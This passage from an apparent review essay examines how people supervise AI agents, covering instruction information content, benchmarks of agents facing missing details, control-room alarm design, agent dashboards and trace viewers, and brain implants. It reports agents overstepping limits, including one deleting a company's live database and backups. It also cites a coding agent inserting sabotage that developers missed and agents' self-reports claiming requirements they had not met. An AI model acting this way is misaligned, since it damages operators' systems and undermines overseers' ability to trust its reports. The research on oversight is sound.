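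Most of the position paper's evidence comes from research on automation in general, on chatbots and on AI-assisted writing. The field studies clearly support the claim that agents produce more than people review, but they provide little evidence on whether reviewers get worse. At He and colleagues' company, the median reviewer commented on as many changes as before, and AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones. Reviewers seem to be spreading a fixed amount of careful review over more work. The Microsoft session lasted 100 minutes, too short for anyone to lose a skill. The laboratory fieldwork isn't independent support, because Passi is also one of the position paper's three authors.

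Researchers could test the claim by planting bugs in code and giving the same reviewers plenty of time to find them, once before they begin supervising agents and again a year later. If the reviewers found fewer bugs the second time, and colleagues who had not supervised agents showed no such decline, supervising agents would be the likely cause.

Mitchell and colleagues blame the way developers build agents and the way employers deploy them. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the employer's choices probably mattered a great deal. Its target counted merged changes, whether or not a person had examined them. With the same agents, a company that required a reviewer's comment before each merge would have had a longer queue and fewer unread changes.

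The proposed remedies include pauses that make people think, training to recognise fatigue, rotating supervisors and giving people time to practise the underlying skill. These could help even if supervision doesn't erode ability, because tired people check badly. They do much less about the volume of work. If 3,000 changes a month each need ten minutes of careful attention, the reviews take 500 hours a month, however the company rotates its reviewers.

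## How little an instruction says and how much an AI system must infer

Reviewers fall behind because agents give them so much to read, but people give agents very little information. The office manager's 100-word instruction about invoices takes two minutes to type and has about 500 characters, or about 500 bits at roughly 1 bit per character of English.

Suppose an operator uses 100 words to ask a coding agent for a program that processes invoices, and the agent writes 2,000 lines of 30 characters each. If we assume that code is about as predictable as English, at roughly one bit per character, the program contains 60,000 bits, 120 times as many as the request. The agent has to supply the rest. Most of it doesn't matter to the operator, who would accept almost any variable names, for example. But she does care whether the program pays duplicate invoices and what it does when a supplier's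 bank details change.

### Where the rest comes from

An AI system infers much of what an operator wants from what it learned in training about what people usually want. If the system would do what she wants without instructions with probability p, her instruction needs to add −log₂ p bits.

| Chance that the model gets a detail right without instructions | Bits she needs to add |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 |
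| 90% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 6.6 |

These are theoretical minimums, but even in ordinary English an unusual wish takes little time to state. An operator can type "Hold any invoice whose bank details have changed" in about 11 seconds. It is harder for her to know that she needs to type it, because she can't see the model's probabilities. Small risks also add up. If the model has a 90 percent chance of getting each of ten unstated details right, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35 percent chance of getting them all right.

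Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products, and left out half of them at a time. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was 70.7 percent for formatting requirements and 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The rule about changed bank details is also conditional. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

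Shared context supplies more of what an instruction leaves out. When Sumner moved Bun to Rust, for example, the old code already defined what the new program had to do. Standing instructions, which the agent reads at the start of every task, save the manager from repeating herself, but they can grow too long. Yang and colleagues found that models followed stated requirements less reliably as the number of requirements rose, with accuracy falling by as much as 19 percent.

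Approvals add very little information. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests. At that rate, an answer carries about 0.37 bits on average, so a user would have to answer more than 1,300 requests to convey as much as the 100-word instruction.

### The Leverage Laws

The manager can state a detail before the agent starts, supply it when the agent stops to ask, or correct the result afterwards. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a ratio that covers all three:

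leverage = human work displaced / (planning time + interruption time + review time)

If an agent does six hours of invoice work, and its operator spends 10 minutes on the instruction, 5 on the agent's questions and 15 on checking, the leverage is 360 minutes / 30 minutes, or 12.

Loosmore argues that an agent needs a certain amount of information to succeed at each task, and that the person chooses only when to provide it. Whatever she leaves out of the plan returns as a question or a correction at a later stage, when dealing with it takes more of her time. This is plausible, but the paper lists how much time the stages take relative to one another as something researchers have yet to measure. The argument also assumes that the task succeeds. If she leaves out the rule about bank details and misses the resulting mistake, she spends no extra time and the company loses the money.

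Information also moves at different speeds in the two directions. Loosmore calculates the time for an exchange as follows:

time = αI / input rate + (1 − α)I / output rate

Suppose a person and an AI agent exchange 1,000 bits of information, and the person can send 10 bits a second and take in 30. If 80 percent of the information comes from her, as it might in planning, the exchange takes 87 seconds. Doubling her sending rate saves 40 seconds, while doubling her receiving rate saves 3. If only 20 percent comes from her, as in a typical review, the exchange takes 47 seconds. Doubling her sending rate then saves 10 seconds, and doubling her receiving rate saves 13.

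Loosmore estimates that input can reach at most about 20 bits a second, the rate given for speech, and expects far more room for improvement in output, because an agent can draw a diagram instead of writing prose. Loosmore claims that a good dashboard conveys "orders of magnitude more bits per second" than a prose summary, but gives no measurements. Zheng and Meister's estimates suggest that the rates for reading and recognising drawings differ by much less.

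The last part of the framework is a minimum planning time. Even if an agent remembered everything about the company, the manager would still have to convey whatever is new about this month's payments. The minimum time is the amount of new information divided by her sending rate. If the new information came to 500 bits and she sent 10 a second, she would need 50 seconds, and the leverage on six hours of work would be 432. That figure is unrealistic because it assumes she already knows exactly what to say and never checks the result. For one-off tasks, then, the speed of typing or talking probably isn't what keeps leverage low. For repeated tasks, she can spread the planning over many runs. Half an hour spent writing rules for a monthly job averages 2.5 minutes a month over a year, plus the time to update them.

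*Leverage Laws* is a preprint by a single author, and nobody appears to have tested its claims. Loosmore proposes a test in which the same people do matched tasks with either faster input or a better display. If both improvements saved the same proportion of time at every stage, the claim about the two directions would be wrong. The floor is harder to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a task is new. Loosmore calls that quantity a theoretical construct and suggests one possible measure, the entropy of the task description given what the agent already knows.

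### What agents do when details are missing

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks for *AM-Bench*, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the rules were either vague or missing. They tested 20 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that runs the model and manages its tools) in 20,160 runs.

| What the instruction lacked | Tasks completed | Tasks completed within the rules |
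|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Rules, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The zero partly reflects the design, since Huang and colleagues judged agents by rules they had not seen and gave them tools for breaking those rules. But agents finished as many tasks without the rules as with them, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would not have noticed a problem. An agent that lacks a goal tends to fail in a more obvious way.

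The two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second of five agents on tasks with complete instructions, but fourth and fifth on average across the other versions of the tasks. A company that picks an agent by its score on fully specified tasks may therefore pick the wrong one for its staff's actual requests.

Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on 69 kinds of routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They varied the wording to produce 2,208 instructions and turned off requests for permission. Depending on the agent and model, between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of runs crossed at least one boundary, either by changing the wrong thing or by doing more than the task needed. The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of all runs or only of those in which the agent acted. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main cause of changes to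 the wrong thing. The agents were hardly more hesitant when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake could do lasting harm.

In a reported 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, an agent that was supposed to be working on a test copy of the system deleted the company's live database and its backups. The instruction had not limited the agent to the test copy.

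### Whether agents notice, and whether they ask

An agent that noticed a gap could ask about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of software faults, shortened so that important details were missing. A language model that had the full report played the user. Without prompting, agents almost never asked anything. When the instructions required them to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the performance it had with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent.

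Most models found it harder to notice that information was missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also gave each model a random mix of full and shortened reports, and told it that asking questions was critical to success. Sonnet 4 chose correctly whether to ask in 89 percent of cases. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama asked about nearly every report, including the full ones.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, choosing details that an agent could neither guess nor look up. An automated stand-in for a colleague answered questions about one of these gaps and replied "irrelevant question" to any others. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex about 14 percent. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more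 than 37 percent. An agent that fails to ask about even one gap usually fails the task.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from existing tests and deleted one or two details from each. On one set of 100 tasks, Opus 4.5 solved all the originals but only 47 percent of the incomplete versions. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it solved 78 percent of the incomplete versions. The table compares results from the three 2026 tests. The Pu and Trinh teams count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts, while Huang and colleagues average over all runs.

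| Test | Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Pu and colleagues, tool use | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 5% or less, by design | 39% |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 5% or less, by design | 9% |
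| Huang and colleagues, goal missing | Average of 20 combinations | 77% | 13% | 37% (estimated) |
| Huang and colleagues, rules missing | Average of 20 combinations | 77% | 0% | 3% (estimated) |

Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking questions without answering any of the agents' questions. They assumed that an agent that asked would then do as well as it had with complete instructions. The estimate for missing rules is low because agents rarely asked about rules, and an agent that doesn't know a folder is off limits has no obvious reason to ask.

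These figures show how much a missing detail can matter, but not how often ordinary requests lack an important one. Pu and colleagues chose the 100 incomplete versions so that, for half of them, agents had failed every trial without the missing detail. All the simulated users also had the right answer ready. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less cooperative, and real users may also not know the answer.

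Each question also interrupts someone. In the test by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked something in 97 percent of attempts and gained about half as much per question as the other models. When they told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When they told it the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and still got about two-thirds of the benefit. An instruction about when to interrupt therefore seems to remove mostly the less useful questions.

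### When the answer has to arrive

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld a detail from agents and then supplied it after a set share of their usual number of steps. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 40 percent of the time if they never received the detail, 78 percent if they received it a tenth of the way through, and 50 percent at three tenths. At seven tenths they succeeded only 39 percent of the time, because by then they had built on the wrong goal. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly.

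The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On coding tasks, clarifying the goal helped even nine tenths of the way through (71 percent, compared with 46 percent without it). On simulated office tasks, agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference. According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the detailed results show this in only a few cases, mostly by small margins.

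When Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through and Claude 50 percent, which is late for a question about the goal.

An agent often has to explore before it can see what is missing, so asking everything at the start isn't a complete answer either. Trinh and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 asked about only 11 percent of the gaps in database tasks when it had the description but could not look at the database. An agent could instead read files first and ask its questions before it changes anything. Sonnet 4 did something close to this in the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. It searched the code first, then asked roughly four questions per task and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with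 six.

### Asking people what they prefer

Some details missing from an instruction, such as the tone of a letter, depend on the reader's taste, while others, such as a file name, have one right answer. Researchers call learning such tastes preference elicitation, and in its active form the system chooses each question based on earlier answers. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes a common version, in which a person repeatedly picks the better of two alternatives and the system uses each answer to choose the next pair.

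A comparison between two alternatives conveys at most 1 bit, however long they are. If each is 300 words long, reading both takes about 2.5 minutes, so conveying 500 bits would take at least 500 comparisons, or about 21 hours. A person could type 500 bits in two minutes. Comparisons are still useful for things that people can judge but not describe. For example, someone may know which of two letters sounds too cold without being able to say why.

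An answer can convey more when the question allows more possible answers. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the simple baseline questioner asks one question at a time, within a fixed number of turns, and offers levels such as 1 to 5. An answer on a five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits. Ten such answers could distinguish nearly 10 million profiles, but only if every answer were equally likely and none could be predicted from the others.

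The order of questions matters too, because a broad question rules out more possibilities than a narrow one. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a model that asks about taste in films begins with broad topics such as genre and era, moves on to directors and visual style, and finishes with details such as special effects and humour. The same paper describes an earlier method, Generative Active Task Elicitation, in which a language model questions people in ordinary language. A free-form answer of 20 words could carry about 100 bits. The question also helps by drawing attention to a choice that the person had not thought about.

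### Whether better inference would remove the problem

Better models may infer whatever people leave out. The study by Yang and colleagues gives this some support, since o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, met more unstated requirements than the smaller Llama 3.3. An agent with years of the manager's correspondence could probably infer many of her habits, and each correct inference would save her from typing a rule or answering a question.

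These savings are largest for people whose wishes are typical. Suppose 95 percent of companies pay the undisputed part of a disputed bill, but hers withholds the full amount until the dispute is over. A model that has learned the usual practice will follow it and, being nearly certain, will have little reason to ask. Learning more about usual practice would make it more certain without correcting its mistake about her company. She gets no warning, because the payment looks like all the others. Once she had corrected the model, a record of her decisions would prevent the same mistake. A record wouldn't help if the right decision depended on something the supplier told her by phone yesterday and she hasn't passed on.

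Defaults can also change. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to write text that readers could skim. Someone who had relied on the old behaviour without asking for it could have lost it even though the model still followed all their instructions.

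People also often don't know what they want until they see a result. Yang and colleagues describe how developers typically start with a short instruction for a model, look at the output, and add a rule when something bothers them. They hadn't thought of the rule when they wrote the first version, so a faster way of sending instructions would not have conveyed it. Quick drafts help, because the manager can react to a list of proposed payments before the agent sends any money. But she has to read every draft, and she learns only from the cases in it, so three months of ordinary payments will not show her what the agent does when a supplier's bank details change.

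## Experiments with displays that help people monitor more

The manager with 300 proposed payments to check would have far less to read if her screen highlighted the few unusual ones. Control-room engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because one operator in a refinery or power station may be responsible for thousands of readings. More recently, researchers have built and tested displays for people who supervise AI agents.

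### Making a problem easy to see

People can find some things without searching for them. In an experiment by the psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade (1980), people looked for a target among up to 30 letters. When the target was the only blue letter, each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds to the time people took to find it. When it was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, people had to combine colour and shape, and each extra letter added about 29 milliseconds.

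If software turns a payment red whenever the supplier's bank details have changed, a manager can find the red lines in a list of 300 payments almost at once. Reading the whole list at 5 seconds a line would take 25 minutes. But the colour helps only if few lines are red and a simple rule can identify the payments that need checking. It may also make her less likely to read the other lines, which could include a payment to a fake supplier whose details have never changed.

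A display can also combine several readings into one shape. Pomerantz, Sager and Stoever (1977) showed people four slanted lines, and people took about 1.9 seconds to find the one that slanted the other way. Adding the same right-angled corner to every line cut this to about 0.75 seconds. The identical corners added no information, but they made the odd figure look very different from the rest.

Control-room designers use this effect by plotting, say, eight readings as distances from a centre and joining the points. Eight normal readings make a regular octagon and an abnormal one distorts it, so the operator can watch one shape instead of eight dials. Carswell and Wickens (1987) found that a triangle made from three readings helped people who had to combine the readings, while separate bars suited people who needed one particular value. An operator who notices a distortion still has to look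 up the abnormal reading's value.

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, displays a process alongside the physical laws and limits it must obey. Suppose 10 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 8 flow out, so the tank should gain 2 litres a minute. With separate gauges, the operator has to do this calculation to notice a leak. An ecological display could draw the expected gain next to the actual one, and a leak would appear as a gap between the two lines. The designer doesn't have to foresee the leak, because any fault that causes water loss produces the same gap.

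Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had a few people run a simulated water-heating plant almost daily for about six months. Some used an ecological display, and the others used one that showed only the state of the equipment. The two groups had similar average times, but people without the ecological display occasionally took up to twice as long as usual. With so few participants, differences in individual skill could explain part of this.

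An agent's payments obey at least one such law, because the bank balance must fall by exactly the amount the agent pays out. A display that compared the balance with the agent's log would reveal a payment missing from the log. But no such law determines whether a supplier is genuine or a letter has the right tone, so for much of an agent's work, designers have no limits to draw on a display.

### How many alarms one person can handle

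With an alarm, the operator doesn't have to watch the reading, as long as there aren't too many alarms. The best-known guidance is *Alarm Systems* (2024), a handbook first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). According to ABB, which sells control systems, the handbook says an operator should receive fewer than one alarm per 10 minutes in steady operation, and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in 10 minutes.

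The table shows these rates and the workload they would create if each alarm took 3 minutes to handle, as assumed earlier for requests from machines.

| New alarms per 10 minutes | Status in industry guidance | Share of one operator's time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | Recommended in steady operation | Under 30% |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | 30–60% |
| More than 10 | Flood | Over 300% |

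Emerson, another supplier, says these targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can perhaps respond to 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but only briefly and only if the alarms are simple.

Many control rooms exceed the recommended alarm rate even on ordinary days. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covers 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third met the recommended rate, about a quarter exceeded it but stayed within the manageable range, and roughly four in ten exceeded the manageable range.

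On 25 September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 a day, or two to three every 10 minutes, and 8,500 during one incident, at 12 a minute. At that rate, an operator would have 5 seconds for each alarm for nearly 12 hours.

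An alarm flood also preceded the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, about one every 2 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, notes other problems as well. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the control system showed a shut valve as open. A clearer screen would not have corrected that reading.

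Plants reduce alarm floods by ranking alarms and suppressing some. ABB gives the handbook's suggested mix as 5 percent high priority, 15 percent medium and the rest low. If that mix held in a flood of 120 alarms in 10 minutes, six would be high priority. One person could read all six in that time, but dealing with them at 3 minutes each would take 18 minutes.

Engineers can program the system to suppress the low-pressure alarms that normally follow when a pump stops. If a pipe also bursts, the alarm for the burst may be suppressed too. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting the handbook's targets may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing.

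The survey and the accident reports show that control rooms receive too many alarms, but they don't show how much a particular way of ranking alarms helps. Researchers have run experiments on something similar with AI agents.

### ParallelPilot, a dashboard for several agents

In September 2026, Long and colleagues described ParallelPilot, which they designed after interviewing 14 developers who use several coding agents at once. Most ran two to four sessions, and all 14 said coordinating and tracking them took effort. Ten arranged their windows to see every session at a glance, but developers still missed questions and errors. They would return to a session and find that the agent had been waiting for an answer.

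ParallelPilot has three parts. A planner reads the list of tasks and warns the developer if two agents would edit the same file or if one task depends on another. A logger records each session and uses a language model to summarise it. A dashboard shows each task as a card, which turns yellow and blinks when the agent has a question and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. A yellow card among blue ones is easy to find for the same reason that Treisman and Gelade's blue letter was. The developer replies in the agent's own window.

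Sixteen developers from one company tested ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes for a project with it and 20 minutes for a similar project without it, and the researchers varied the order. Each project consisted of six tickets, or small coding tasks. The developers gave the ratings in the table, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
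| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success at redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The developers completed tickets 63 percent faster with ParallelPilot and supervised about one more agent at the busiest moment. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it to their current setup. The gains in feeling in control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant. Sixteen people could easily be too few to detect a modest improvement, but the rating for noticing rose more than ten times as much as the rating for redirecting.

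The 63 percent figure may understate the benefit. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, and anyone who finished all six tickets had no more to work on. But the developers didn't have to review the code, and the researchers checked only that the reported changes existed, so the code for some of the extra tickets may contain faults. Long and colleagues also tested the three parts together, so the planner, which spares the developer some thinking, may have contributed more than the dashboard.

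When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the setup without it. A yellow card marks an agent that has stopped, but an agent that is doing the wrong thing without stopping has a blue one. Some developers also knew less about each agent's work when they used the dashboard. Without it, they had to work out where each session stood whenever they returned to it, which refreshed their memory. One described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation".

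### Viewers for what an agent has done

Once developers know that something needs attention, they usually look at the agent's trace, the record of its steps. Raw traces are hard to use. In a test for *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people had 10 minutes to answer five questions about traces in a command-line viewer. They gave 2 correct answers in 25 attempts.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a trace as a branching diagram with failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it went wrong and why, viewing five traces in VibeTrace and five as ordinary logs. In a similar comparison in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people looked up facts about long agent runs, such as how the agent had spent its time. Both displays in that study contained the same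 kinds of information, so the new one could help only by making it easier to find.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers to research questions were right. The new display listed what a correct answer required, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the assumptions the agent had made. Each item linked to the matching part of the agent's trace.

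| Study | People | Seconds per question, old display | Seconds per question, new display | Correct, old display | Correct, new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 44 | 76% | 95% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 145 | 90 | 80% | 93% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | 233 | 221 | 73% | 77% |

The Yan and Zhao teams asked people questions whose answers were in the trace. Their displays greatly reduced searching, which suggests that much of the difficulty was a channel limit. The results are rough, because part of the accuracy gain in the Zhao study comes from one very low score of 50 percent with the older display. People in both studies also knew exactly what they were looking for, which a supervisor often doesn't.

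The correctness of an agent's answer can depend on facts missing from the trace, such as a better website that the agent never opened. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the gain in accuracy from 73 to 77 percent amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants caught wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. They could search the web themselves, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

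### What summaries leave out

A summary lets one person cover much more work. An average request to a coding agent produces 3,200 words, which take over 13 minutes to read, while a 100-word summary takes 25 seconds. A manager could therefore read 32 summaries in the time it takes to read one full log. Suppose that one run in 32 contains a serious mistake. If she reads one log at random, she has about a 3 percent chance of picking the one with the mistake. If she reads all 32 summaries, she finds the mistake whenever the summary mentions it, so she has a 50 percent chance even if summaries mention only half of the mistakes.

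But the summaries don't help people catch mistakes that the writer missed or left out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary in an earlier test with 12 people. The table shows how often people correctly judged the agent's answer.

| Summary | When the agent's answer was wrong | When it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
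| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The test was small, and each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and compared the prices, but not that it copied the wrong price. The checklist worked better but took the longest, at almost 9 minutes a question compared with about 6.5 for the others.

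People who rely on a summary of the work also have to trust whoever wrote it. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, and if the agent claimed to have met a requirement, they marked it as met even when the claim was false. In the final study, people who wrongly accepted an answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed to the higher confidence. An AI system that wrote its own checklists could also repeat its errors in them.

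Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, designers and product managers, who also questioned the reliability of agents' summaries of their own work. They preferred displays based on what the agent observably did. Without relying on the agent's account, software can record that an agent ran a command and that the command failed. This record is harder to get wrong, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose that command. ParallelPilot keeps the raw record behind each summary so that readers can check it. A manager could also compare randomly chosen full logs with their summaries to estimate how often the summaries omit something important.

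### From noticing to correcting

In another of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use the web-browsing agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

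Even an explicit warning may not stop developers from accepting malicious code. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had put into their code. When a monitor warned them about it, 56 percent still accepted the code, and they reported not dwelling on the warnings. A developer who sees a warning still has to decide whether it is a false alarm, which requires understanding the code.

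Some tools make it easier to correct an agent. With VibeTrace, a user can return to an earlier step, tell the agent what to do differently and let it continue from there, keeping the work done before that step. The tool also turns corrections into written guidance for later tasks. Yan and colleagues tested this guidance without people. Software ran automated tests on the agent's code and sent the agent a fixed message. After a failure, the message was to look for the cause more carefully. With the resulting guidance, the agent succeeded in 68 percent of its attempts at 20 new programming tasks, compared with 65 percent without it. The difference is about the size of the normal variation between runs. The test doesn't show what a knowledgeable person's corrections would achieve, since the fixed message didn't identify what was wrong.

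Zhao and colleagues used a second AI system to do the noticing and correcting. It compared each agent's files with its assignment and told the agent what was missing. After one such check, the share of runs that completed the task rose from 44 to 78 percent for one small model and from 92 to 98 percent for the most capable one. The score measured only whether 15 required files existed, which software can easily verify. The researchers suggest live steering by people as a subject for future experiments. If an agent forgot to produce a payment report, such software could find the gap and have the agent fill it without the manager. If the agent misjudged a supplier, a good display could draw her attention to the payment in a second, but she would still have to phone the supplier.

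## Trials of brain implants as a faster channel

A clearer display gets information to the manager sooner, but she still answers with her fingers or her voice. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, considers fingers too slow. In remarks that Zheng and Meister quote, he described the company's long-term purpose as "a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 he predicted that the output of Neuralink's first product would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

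If he is right, an operator could one day instruct and correct agents at closer to the agents' pace. This only works if people have much more ready to express than they can say or type. Researchers have so far tried these implants on people with paralysis, many of whom have also lost their speech.

### Decoding writing and speech

Most of the implants are small arrays of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. The user tries to move, and software trained on that person's earlier attempts works out the intended movement from the activity of neurons near the electrodes. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for speech. Every 80 milliseconds the software estimates which of 39 speech sounds the user is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words from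 a vocabulary of 125,000.

Because the language model selects plausible sentences, its mistakes can be fluent. The user of this system rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. An AI agent might have no reason to question an instruction that contained this kind of mistake.

In a 2021 trial, a man with a spinal cord injury typed 90 characters, or 18 words, a minute by imagining that he was writing with a pen. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review, gives the accuracy as 94 percent, or over 99 percent with autocorrection. The best earlier method, in which people moved a cursor to each letter, had reached about 40 characters a minute.

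Willett, Kunz and colleagues decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023). According to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, 23.8 percent of the decoded words were wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and 9.1 percent with a 50-word vocabulary. Another team reached 78 words a minute in the same year, with 25 percent of words wrong.

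In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues asked two paralysed people to attempt the finger movements of ordinary typing. The faster participant typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 percent of them wrong. Nature Asia reports that this is 81 percent of an able-bodied person's typing speed on a smartphone, but it is 61 percent of the 36 words a minute that Palin and colleagues measured.

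In October 2026, Neuralink announced the year's highest speed, 75 words a minute with 5.8 percent of words wrong, reached by a participant with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses people. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the result comes from one person in the first week of use. The company has not published a peer-reviewed paper or said whether the person was, for instance, copying sentences or holding a conversation. It plans to enrol about six people in the trial, whose main purpose is to count medical problems in the first year.

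The bits-per-second figures in the table are based on five characters a word and 1 bit a character, as in Zheng and Meister's estimate for a typist. Nothing is subtracted for errors.

| What the user attempted | People | Words a minute | Bits a second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2021 | 1 | 18 | 1.5 | 6% of characters |
| Speech, 2023, vocabulary of 125,000 words | 1 | 62 | 5.2 | 23.8% of words |
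| Speech, 2023, vocabulary of 1,024 words | 1 | 78 | 6.5 | 25% of words |
| Typing, 2026 | 2 | 22 and 9 | 1.8 and 0.8 | 1.6% of words for the faster typist |
| Speech with sound, copying sentences, 2026 | 1 | 31 | 2.6 | Under 1% of words |
| Silent speech, copying sentences, 2026 | 1 | 50 | 4.1 | 3.5% of words |
| Speech, Neuralink, 2026 | 1 | 75 | 6.3 | 5.8% of words |

The speeds for speech are near or above the average typist's 52 words a minute, except for speech with sound, at 31. Even the fastest is only about half the speed of ordinary speech. The rows for copying sentences come from Card and colleagues, whose participant was more accurate when he made sounds than when he only moved his face. Their headline accuracy of 99.2 percent is for sentences he read off a screen, while their headline average of 56 words a minute is for what he chose to say at home.

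### Two years at home

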